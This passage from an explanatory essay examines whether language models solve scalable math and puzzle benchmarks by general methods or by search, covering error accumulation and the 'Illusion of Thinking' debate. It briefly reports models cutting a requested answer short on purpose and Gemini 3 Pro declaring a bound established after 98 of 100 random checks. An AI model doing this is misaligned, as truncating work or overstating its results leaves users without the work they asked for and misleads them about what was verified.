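The Endless Exam comes closer to the original experiment. Zhang gave four 2026 models several construction problems at four sizes each and collected two answers per size. The best possible answers are mostly unknown, so each valid answer gets a score for quality. For most of these problems, a score of 1 means the answer matches the best published construction. Invalid answers score 0. The baseline is the better of a programmed mathematical construction and the result of a ten-second search.

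One problem asks for a network with as many points as possible, where each point has at most three links and you can get from any point to any other in at most k steps. The table gives the average scores.

| Maximum steps, k | Points in the best published network | Baseline | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 132 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
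| 8 | 360 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The baseline and GPT-6 Astra compare much as the searcher and Flash Thinking do. The baseline is already poor at k = 6, where Astra nearly matches the best published network. Astra's score falls only at larger k. At k = 10, Astra's networks are still about four times as large as the baseline's. Qwen's average scores stay close to the baseline's, partly because half of its answers at the three smaller sizes were invalid. With two answers per size, small differences between models mean little.

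These scores mean something slightly different from results on MathConstruct, where every problem has a known general solution. On these problems, a model can only be compared with other known methods, and the baseline may itself use a good mathematical idea. The problem of *cap sets* is an example. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three distinct points sum to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In 12 dimensions, Astra built one by pairing every point of a 112-point set in six dimensions with every point of another copy. This gives 112², or 12,544 points, 97% of the published record.

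Astra's result and the baseline both have exactly 12,544 points. This match doesn't suggest that Astra merely searched, because this baseline is not a simple search. In ten dimensions, for example, the ten-second search found 1,140 points, while the baseline had 2,240. A tester who wants to rule out search needs a separate search result for comparison.

Astra's results on a similar network problem, with up to four links per point and a limit of k steps, give a reason to doubt that it had one method for all sizes. It gave one answer at each size and scored 0.53 at k = 5, 0.98 at k = 6 and 0.15 at k = 7. Its network had roughly 730 points at k = 6 but only 195 at k = 7. Any network that meets the limit of six steps also meets the limit of seven, so the k = 6 answer would have scored about 0.55 at k = 7. The score at k = 6 is consistent with a known network of 728 points, built from a structure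 called a generalised hexagon, which has no counterpart at k = 7. If Astra used that network, it had no comparable method for k = 7.

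## Generalising from small cases

A model can combine search with reasoning by solving small instances exhaustively, looking for a pattern in the answers and extending it to larger sizes. If the pattern holds for every size, the model has found a general solution. But a pattern can fit all the small cases and fail on larger ones, and the small cases alone aren't enough to rule this out.

Balunović and colleagues regard this kind of generalising as meaningful reasoning, but their scores give some reason for caution. Their search-and-infer agent, which follows this procedure, averaged 18.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 9.9% for search alone, but its robust accuracy was only 5.8%. About two-thirds of its average score therefore came from problems on which it failed at least one instance. Slips or slow programs may explain some of those failures, but in others the agent probably had a pattern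 that didn't hold for every size, or no pattern.

### A pattern that holds

One MathConstruct problem comes from the 2014 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students. It asks for a given number of pairs of positive integers x < y such that

∛(7x² − 13xy + 7y²) = y − x + 1

OpenAI's o1 solved every instance, including one that asked for 32 pairs. Flash Thinking solved none.

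Both models typically began by writing d for the difference y − x. Cubing both sides and collecting terms then gives a quadratic equation in x:

x² + dx + (4d² − d³ − 3d − 1) = 0

This has whole-number solutions only if its discriminant, 4d³ − 15d² + 12d + 4, is a perfect square. Both models tried small values of d to see which ones work. o1 got 6, 12, 20 and 30, and recognised them as products of consecutive integers: 2 × 3, 3 × 4, 4 × 5 and 5 × 6. Setting d = m(m + 1) leads to formulas for the pairs, which o1 gave in an equivalent form:

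x = m³ + m² − 2m − 1 and y = m³ + 2m² − m − 1

For m = 2, 3 and 4, these give the pairs (7, 13), (29, 41) and (71, 91). Larger values of m give as many pairs as an instance requires.

In the attempt that Balunović and colleagues print, Flash Thinking listed 6, 20, 30, 90 and 1,000. It omitted 12, 42, 56 and 72, and wrongly included 1,000. It then compared the ratios between neighbouring values, which run from 1.5 to about 11, and multiplied by 3 or 10 to produce more values. The first new value, 300, fails. The pattern is hard to see in a list with gaps and an error, so a short program that listed the small cases correctly might have helped a good deal.

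o1 wrote that the discriminant is a perfect square "precisely when" d belongs to its list, but its answer contains no proof of this. (OpenAI hides o1's full train of thought, so the model may have had one.) There is a short proof. The discriminant factors as (d − 2)²(4d + 1), so for any d other than 2 it is a perfect square exactly when 4d + 1 is. Every odd square has the form (2m + 1)² = 4m(m + 1) + 1, so d has to be m(m + 1). At d = 2 the discriminant is zero, but x would be −1.

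So o1 did have the general solution, even if it only guessed that the pattern continues.

### Searching for the rule itself

A program can find a general rule by brute force if it searches through rules instead of objects. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) describes a program that receives solutions and non-solutions to a puzzle at several sizes. It looks for constraints that all the solutions satisfy, such as a fixed total in every row. To apply those constraints at new sizes, it then needs formulas for the numbers in them.

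In one of the puzzles, a solution is a table of 0s and 1s with v rows. Each column contains k ones, and any two rows both have a one in exactly λ columns. The examples include these:

| λ | v | k | Columns in the table | Ones in each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 7 |

To find formulas for the last two columns, the program tries constants, then the inputs λ, v and k, then 20 simple functions of one input, such as x(x − 1)/2. If none of these fits, it combines them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, starting with the shortest combinations. It finds that the number of columns is λv(v − 1) / (k(k − 1)) and the number of ones in each row is λ(v − 1) / (k − 1). Both formulas are correct for every table of this kind.

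Simonis calls the method brute force, and it takes seconds at most. By a rough count, there are fewer than ten million formulas with three parts, whatever the size of the table, while the number of ways to fill the table rises from 2⁶⁰ in the first example to 2¹¹² in the last. So a model that beats a search through objects may still have found its rule by trying one formula after another, though a correct rule found this way is just as general.

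The same program shows how a wrong rule can pass a test. In Simonis's evaluation, it classified every test case correctly for all 15 types of puzzle. One type was a variant of the queens puzzle in which the pieces also attack along repeated knight's moves. The program had missed that constraint, but by chance none of the test cases depended on it. When Simonis used the learned rules to generate new arrangements, most were invalid. A benchmark that has a model produce objects, as MathConstruct does, is more likely to expose such a gap than one that has it judge whether a given object is valid.

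AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, leaves the choice of rules to a language model. The model repeatedly rewrites programs, and the system keeps the ones that score best. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a "generalizer mode" in which each program has to work for any n and is scored on its results over a range of n. They hoped the model would spot a pattern in its own solutions for small n. To get programs that generalise, they showed the model earlier solutions only for small n, because they found that more data didn't necessarily help.

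One success concerned Kakeya sets, which are sets of points containing a line in every direction. In the version that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the coordinates of the points are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, as hours do at 12. The aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that needs at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. At p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 available points. The result slightly improves the best earlier bound.

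Georgiev and colleagues didn't rely on the pattern alone. They had Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, derive and prove formulas for the sizes of such sets, and they compared the formulas with actual counts at several primes. In one case they also used a third system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

### Patterns that fail later

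Moser's circle problem is the standard example of a pattern that holds in small cases and then fails. Put n points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle. The lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n from 1 to 5, but for n = 6 there are 31 regions instead of the 32 that doubling would give.

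Other patterns hold for much longer before failing. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, but the smallest n for which it fails is 906,150,257, so a search that stopped at 900 million would have found no exception.

Richard Guy collected dozens of misleading patterns in 1988 and named the cause "the strong law of small numbers". There are too few small numbers for all their uses, so the same ones turn up in unrelated places. This is a particular problem for a search-and-infer agent, because exhaustive search restricts it to small cases, where coincidences are most common.

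What counts as small depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues also asked AlphaEvolve for a set of N numbers, again modulo a prime p and with N about √p, whose pairs have few distinct sums and few distinct products. A known construction keeps both counts to roughly N^(3/2). They scored each program by its average over several primes, as in the generalizer mode. For primes near a billion, where N is about 31,600, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better than N^(3/2).

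After analysing the program, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from N being relatively small and would disappear as N grew. The advantage fades at a rate that depends on log log N, which is about 2.3 at N = 31,600 and would double only when N had 47 digits. Testing more primes of a practical size would therefore not have shown that the advantage disappears.

### Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad

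The sixth problem of the 2025 IMO led models to more than one false pattern. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that cover all but one square in each row and each column of an n × n grid, with n = 2025. Only six of about 600 contestants solved it, and none of the models tested in *ComBench* did.

An obvious approach is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill each side of it with strips. This takes n − 1 tiles on each side, or 2n − 2 in total. For n = 2 and n = 3, that gives the minimum numbers of tiles, 2 and 4. For n = 4 it gives 6, as shown on the left below, but the arrangement on the right needs only 5. Dots mark uncovered squares, and each letter labels one tile.

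```
. A A A        A . B B
B . C C        A C C .
B D . E        . C C D
B D F .        E E . D
```

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Reasoning*, gave the problem to GPT-5, which confidently answered 2n − 2, or 4,048 tiles. They then told it to enumerate small cases and check its code. Its exhaustive search found minima of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11 for n from 2 to 8. GPT-5 dropped the formula because the minimum for n = 4 was 5, where the formula gives 6.

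GPT-5 also proposed (3n − 1)/2, rounded down, which fits all seven minima. At n = 9 it gives 13, but 12 tiles are enough. Gemini 3 Pro proposed 3n/2, rounded down, which is wrong at n = 2. Both formulas give 3,037 for the original problem.

Wu and colleagues then pointed out that 2025 is 45² and suggested looking at perfect squares. GPT-5 found tilings with 5, 12, 21 and 32 tiles for n = 4, 9, 16 and 25, and proposed the formula n + 2√n − 3. This is correct for perfect squares and gives 2,112 at n = 2025. For other values of n, the minimum number of tiles is the same expression rounded up. Wu and colleagues describe their suggestion as a general heuristic that needs no special knowledge of the problem. That description seems generous, since GPT-5 already had the data for small n and mainly needed to be told which cases to compare.

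The new formula was still a guess. GPT-5 had found tilings with 21 and 32 tiles but hadn't shown that fewer wouldn't suffice, because exhaustive search is infeasible by n = 16. Gemini 3 Pro's method for proving this was to choose covered squares such that any rectangle containing two of them also contains an uncovered square. No tile can then cover two of the chosen squares, so there must be at least as many tiles as chosen squares.

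In the diagonal arrangement, the method can be applied to the 2n − 2 squares directly above and below the diagonal. Any rectangle that contains two of these squares also contains part of the diagonal, so this arrangement needs 2n − 2 tiles. GPT-5's first answer mistakenly assumed that no other arrangement needs fewer.

The full problem requires finding enough such squares in every possible arrangement. Gemini 3 Pro tested its procedure for choosing them on 100 random arrangements at n = 10, and it worked for 98. In the condensed transcript, the model then writes that the bound is established. A bound on the minimum has to hold for all arrangements, so the two failures should have prompted further checking. The bound is correct, and Wu and colleagues report that the construction agrees with a published solution.

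The assumption about the diagonal can also appear in an attempted proof. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reproduces a model's solution that reorders the columns until the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal, and asserts that the number of tiles stays the same. In the right-hand grid above, this means putting the columns in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, which separates columns 2 and 3 and so splits the square tile C.

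Georgiev and colleagues tried the problem in AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, asking for a program that works for every n but scoring it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve reached the minimum for the perfect squares, although some of its programs found a working tiling by chance, without any identifiable principle. The program whose results they plotted was inconsistent at other sizes. A tester who used only perfect squares would have judged that program to be a general solution.

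### Guessing an answer and proving it

*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a system finds the right answer and how often it can also prove it. In its method, GPT-5.4 first writes programs that solve a limited range of cases, then generalises from their output to propose an answer. A second model, trained to write Lean proofs, tries both to prove and to disprove that the answer is correct. If a disproof succeeds, GPT-5.4 has to propose a different answer.

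| Problems | Right answers without enumeration | Right answers with enumeration | Answers also proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 346 from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest | 290 | 303 | 17 |
| 75 from contests held in 2026 | 58 | 68 | 18 |

Looking at small cases helped, especially on the 2026 problems, which are too recent to be in GPT-5.4's training data. Attempts at disproof helped much less and corrected only one answer. The system proved few of its answers, even with 32 parallel proof attempts per problem. This is probably mostly because proofs are hard to write in Lean, so the lack of a proof doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 guessed the answer. It may have had a sound informal argument for many of the answers it didn't prove.

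A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do the whole task alone on the Putnam problems, it produced 134 proofs whose answers were not in an acceptable form and eight with a proper answer. One problem was to find the smallest possible value of a quantity, and the model answered, in effect, "the smallest possible value of that quantity". Lean accepted this because the statement is true.

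An answer can also be correct but incomplete. *Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of solving x² − 4x = 0, where a model can propose x = 0 and prove that it is a solution, but miss x = 4. The paper argues that proposing an answer and proving it are separate skills, and that tests of formal mathematics often skip the first by supplying the answer. When GPT-4.1 was asked to translate problems into Lean with the answer as part of the statement, the correct answer appeared properly in 78.8% of its translations if the answer was supplied, but in only 26.7% if the model had to find it.

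IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities, penalises models for generalising from examples. A typical task is to find the largest C for which a² + b² ≥ Cab holds for all positive a and b. A model might try a = b = 1, which shows that C is at most 2, then try a few other pairs, find that they allow larger values, and answer 2. The answer is right, but the solution fails because a few pairs cannot show that the inequality holds for every positive pair. The model could prove that it does by rewriting a² + b² ≥ 2ab as (a − b)² ≥ 0.

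The stricter rule suits a benchmark that grades reasoning. On MathConstruct, the verifier checks the object itself, so a model that relies on a false pattern loses the point as soon as an instance goes beyond the sizes where the pattern holds. A correct guess gets the same score as a proved rule. This is acceptable if the tester wants to know whether the model has a method that works, but the score doesn't measure whether the model had good reason to trust that method.

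### When a finite number of cases is enough

Sometimes a few cases are enough to determine the general formula. If a quantity is a polynomial in n of degree at most d, its values at d + 1 different points determine it. Suppose two such polynomials agree at d + 1 points. Their difference is zero at all of those points, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d zeros, so the two polynomials must be the same.

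The circle problem is a good illustration. The regions can be counted by drawing the lines one at a time. Each line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line that it crosses inside the circle. There are n(n − 1)/2 lines, and every choice of four points produces exactly one crossing, so the number of regions is

1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

The formula is a polynomial of degree 4. Anyone who knows the degree can work out the remaining values from the first five, even without the rest of the formula. The only polynomial of degree at most 4 that passes through 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gives 31 at n = 6, which rules out the doubling that those five values suggest.

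The limit on the degree has to come from an argument about the problem, such as the one about lines and crossings, because any five values fit some polynomial of degree at most 4, whatever rule produced them.

The same principle applies to o1's formulas for the cube-root problem. Cubing turns both sides of the equation into polynomials in m of degree at most 6, so seven correct pairs are enough to prove that the formulas work for every m from 2 upwards. The verifier accepted all 32 pairs in o1's answer. If o1 computed them from its formulas, as claimed, that one instance proves the formulas correct. It doesn't prove that there are no other pairs, but the problem didn't require that.

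A recurrence, a rule that computes each term of a sequence from earlier ones, can play the same part as a limit on the degree. Sun and colleagues give an example from the 1990 Putnam, in which a sequence starts with 2, 3 and 6 and continues by the rule

Tₙ = (n + 4)Tₙ₋₁ − 4nTₙ₋₂ + (4n − 8)Tₙ₋₃

The model's program printed 16 terms, beginning 2, 3, 6, 14, 40, 152, and the model recognised them as n! + 2ⁿ. Matching 16 terms does not prove that the formula gives the 17th, but the rule that generates the sequence can be used to prove it for every term. Both n! and 2ⁿ obey the rule, and so does their sum. Since the rule computes each term from the three before it, agreement on the first three terms guarantees agreement on all the rest.

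An argument can also reduce an infinite number of cases to a finite list. In another of Sun and colleagues' problems, the task is to find the shortest possible side of a certain triangle with whole-number lengths, and GPT-5.4 found 245 by enumeration. That side, x, and the two other lengths in the problem, y and z, satisfy 12x = 119y + 250z. If x were 244 or less, y could be at most 24 and z at most 11, which leaves at most 264 combinations. The Lean proof checks each one, and none works.

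## Why a model that knows the method still fails on large instances

A model can know the general solution to a problem and still get large instances wrong because of *execution errors*, which are slips in carrying out a correct method. Balunović and colleagues attributed Flash Thinking's decline on large instances to such errors. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model was using brute-force search.

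### How small errors add up

Suppose a model knows that putting (i − j)² in row i and column j solves the matrix problem, but gets each entry wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. An n × n matrix has n² entries, so the probability that the whole answer is right is

(1 − ε)^(n²)

If ε is 0.001, this comes to 90% for n = 10, 67% for n = 20 and 8% for n = 50. To reach 90% at n = 50, the model would have to get no more than about one entry in 24,000 wrong. The verifier rejects a matrix with even one wrong entry, because changing any single entry of this matrix raises its rank to 4 when n is at least 4.

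The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses it to show that if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without a mistake drops to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps.

Real error rates are not constant, as Sinha and colleagues found with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then had them keep a running total as new words came in. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, almost never got the first step wrong, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. When the researchers edited the conversation to include wrong totals, the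 models' accuracy at turn 100 dropped. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show this drop.

In another test, models had to add up the values of a whole list of words in one response. Sinha and colleagues found that the longest list on which each model was still right at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to one error in about 10,000, 1,900 and 540 steps. The prompt told all three models what to do, so the 18-fold difference in the list length they can handle need not reflect any difference in the method they know.

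### Accuracy on tasks with a known procedure

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues measured the decline on four tasks that have simple, well-known procedures. The models had to add n whole numbers between 0 and 100, check whether n brackets are properly nested, decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, or find the number at a given position in a list of n numbers. The researchers tested 12 values of n, up to 500.

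They fitted each model's accuracy with an exponential curve:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the curve's value at size zero and p∞ is the floor it approaches on very large instances. The decay scale ν determines how fast accuracy falls. Each time n grows by ν, the gap between accuracy and the floor shrinks to 37% of what it was.

On the addition task, ν was about 26 for the smallest of the five models (1.5 billion parameters) and about 364 for the largest (70 billion). With p₀ at 100% and a floor of zero, the small model would add 100 numbers correctly 2% of the time and the large one 76%. Addition requires no search, so accuracy can decline steeply without it.

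On the bracket task, the larger models' accuracy levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question. Smaller models' accuracy fell towards zero because they often failed to give an answer. Flat accuracy on large instances is therefore no evidence of a general solution if the model could be guessing.

All five models are from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, released in January 2025, and newer models can handle much longer tasks. On the same simplified curve, the 70-billion-parameter model would fall to 80% at about 81 numbers. GPT-5 stayed at 80% up to 2,176 numbers, on a task where it also had to look up each number.

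An exponential curve doesn't fit every task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the formula for independent errors fits their data poorly. To explain this, they assume that a model makes small errors in attention, which is how it weighs the earlier parts of a text when it produces the next token. They also assume that these errors accumulate over a long text, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold.

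The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. If q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve with the curve for independent errors, with both set to reach 50% accuracy at the same length.

| Length, as a multiple of the length at which accuracy is 50% | Independent errors | Accumulated noise, q = 2 |
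|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | over 99.9% |
| ½ | 71% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then falls quickly, so a sudden drop isn't a reliable sign that a method has stopped working. The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1).

The expected curve of accuracy against length did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro at all on the addition of two long numbers, where its errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fell along the expected curve. An irregular curve may therefore be better evidence than a steep one that a model is not using a single general method.

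### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the decline reflects more than slips. The Apple team gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

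In "The Illusion of Thinking", the accuracy of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell to nearly zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, most of the models reached that point at around eight or nine disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The paper concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

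Accuracy falls steeply partly because size is measured in disks, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves. On a graph, accuracy would appear to collapse even for a model that knew the method and made an independent error on 0.5% of moves. It would solve five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53%, nine disks 8% and ten disks less than 1%.

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, that the models might be running out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. An earlier version of the reply calculated that only much smaller puzzles would fit, because it assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. After correcting this, Lawsen accepted that the models fail well before they reach the token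 limit, and argued instead that they cut their answers short on purpose. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the first wrong move comes early, typically within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves for ten disks. This answers the point about space well, because a solution that merely stops early is incomplete but contains no wrong move. It answers the possibility of execution errors less well, because a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong makes its first error around move 100 on average.

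But a constant 1% error rate per move can't fully explain the failures, because it would give a success rate of only 73% with five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, while it got past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire shortest solution for ten, so the correct early moves are the same in both. Chance may explain some of this difference, but the model may also have approached the longer task differently from the start.

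Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so that it always chose the most probable token. It still failed at eight disks. That rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but not the kind of noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which doesn't depend on random sampling.

#### Puzzles with no solution

The most obvious mistake involved the River Crossing puzzle, in which n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a boat with k seats. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original experiments used a three-seat boat for larger groups, including groups of six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that instances with six or more pairs have no solution with that boat, so every model was bound to fail them.

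An exhaustive search would have exposed this almost immediately. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³, or 8,192, positions. A program can follow every legal crossing from the starting position and find that no route gets everyone across.

Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs and argued that their conclusion still held, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave only solvable instances to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got a very different result. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-seat boat, and it reliably solved 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. Its worst results were for four and five pairs in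 a three-seat boat.

A four-seat boat allows a simple general solution in which one pair stays in the boat and takes the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule is never broken, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues mention solutions of up to 200 moves, which is consistent with this method, though they don't describe the method Gemini used.

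The four-seat method doesn't work with five pairs and three seats, but that puzzle has at most 2,048 positions to search. With 100 pairs and four seats, there are up to 2²⁰¹. Gemini was reliable on the 100-pair puzzle, where blind search is hopeless, but struggled with the five-pair puzzle, which is easy to search. This is strong evidence that it had a method for the four-seat puzzle, and it means that an average over all the instances would have been misleading.

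#### Writing a program or following instructions

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports "very high accuracy". The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for good statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues responded that the algorithms for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models can reason through the steps themselves. The models may indeed have remembered the program, but a correct program is a general solution even if it was remembered, so Lawsen's test is more relevant to whether a model has one.

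The Apple team also put the algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy barely changed. They found this surprising because following a method should be easier than finding one. But if the models already knew the method, being given it would add little, and they would still make slips. Raju and Netrapalli gave their models a rule for choosing each disk and labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised list of moves wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, following the curve expected from accumulated noise.

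Shojaee and colleagues supplied a search algorithm for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. The algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. Writing out such a search is laborious, so the models' lack of improvement when given the algorithm is weak evidence about whether a direct method would have helped.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection about space by asking Gemini for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. It still failed consistently at around eight disks, which they took as evidence of a deeper limitation. But the model still had to get all 255 moves right, so slips could add up as before. Their view is better supported by a second experiment, in which two copies of Gemini took turns moving. In most attempts, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without ever finishing,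 which occasional slips wouldn't cause.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept errors from accumulating. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, the strategy and the current position, and asked for one move at a time. They repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. With this method, the system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

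The effect of voting is enormous. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a model without voting would have a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ of getting every move right. If the model instead votes on each move until one option leads by three votes, the chance is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found it.

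Voting only helps if the errors are mostly random, and on Checkers Jumping they are not. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave newer models a direct strategy for that puzzle and asked for one move at a time. At most positions the models were almost never wrong, but at a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, so voting tended to select the wrong move.

The models made fewer errors at these positions when they had to work out several moves ahead. Using a procedure based on this lookahead, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. A model can thus have a correct method available and still keep making the same mistake.

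### Telling a missing method from a slip

A tester can reduce slips by asking for a more compact answer. Any matrix of rank at most 3 is the product of a table with three columns and a table with three rows. At n = 50, asking for those two tables cuts the answer from 2,500 numbers to 300. With an error rate of 0.001 per number, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 8% to 74%, and the verifier can multiply the tables and check the result. However, the request also hints at the matrix's structure.

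For the Tower of Hanoi, the tester could ask which disk moves at step 700,000 of the 20-disk solution. Raju and Netrapalli supplied a rule that gives the disk's number as the position of the first 1, counting from the right, in the step number's binary form. For 700,000 that is the sixth digit, so disk 6 moves. A model can answer this without listing any moves, but the tester needs to ask several such questions to make it unlikely that the model could pass by guessing.

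Letting the model run code prevents most slips in carrying out the method, but it also makes search much easier, so the tester has to read the program to see whether it uses the method or searches. The model can also fail to write a working program, particularly in an unfamiliar language. In *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026), 14 small open models wrote programs for puzzle games with unusual instruction sets. In a game with only one instruction, 89% of first attempts weren't valid programs. The best model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 of the 92 tasks on the first attempt and 56 with up to four more attempts after seeing its errors. The test is fairer if the model can use a familiar language and fix its mistakes.

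The location of the errors also helps distinguish a wrong method from a mistake in applying a correct one. Suppose a 50 × 50 matrix fails the rank condition, but deleting one row and the matching column leaves a valid 49 × 49 matrix. Then the model very likely knew a method and made a mistake in that row or column. If no small deletion repairs the matrix, a wrong method is more likely.

A model's first illegal move may come well after its first mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints part of Qwen3-4B's answer to the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and describes the answer as correct up to move 22, after which the model tries to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. But in the shortest solution, disk 5 leaves the first peg at move 16, so the model must have departed from that solution at least seven moves before it broke a rule. Comparing its answer with the reference solution therefore gives a better idea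 of what went wrong than checking only for illegal moves.

The tester can also compare the decline in accuracy with the much steeper decline that blind search would produce. In the matrix problem, going from n = 6 to n = 7 multiplies the number of candidates for a search by about 280 billion. At an error rate of 0.001, the same step lowers the accuracy of a model that knows the formula from 96.5% to 95.2%. The comparison is less useful for puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer itself grows exponentially.

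The length of a model's reasoning is another clue to whether it is searching, because a written search needs more tokens as the number of candidates grows. In Laber and colleagues' experiments, doubling the length of the list in the position task made correct responses only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle like one of Apple's four. The model's plans were close to the shortest possible, and its token use grew in proportion to the number of logical steps.

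## What happens to the search baseline on large instances

Exhaustive search always fails on large enough instances, so the baseline scores zero. A model can beat that score with a general solution or with a rough heuristic that happens to give a valid answer, and beating it doesn't show which one the model used. Many problems also ask for the largest or smallest object of some kind, and at large sizes nobody knows the best possible answer. A tester then has to compare the model's answer with the best known object or a proven bound.

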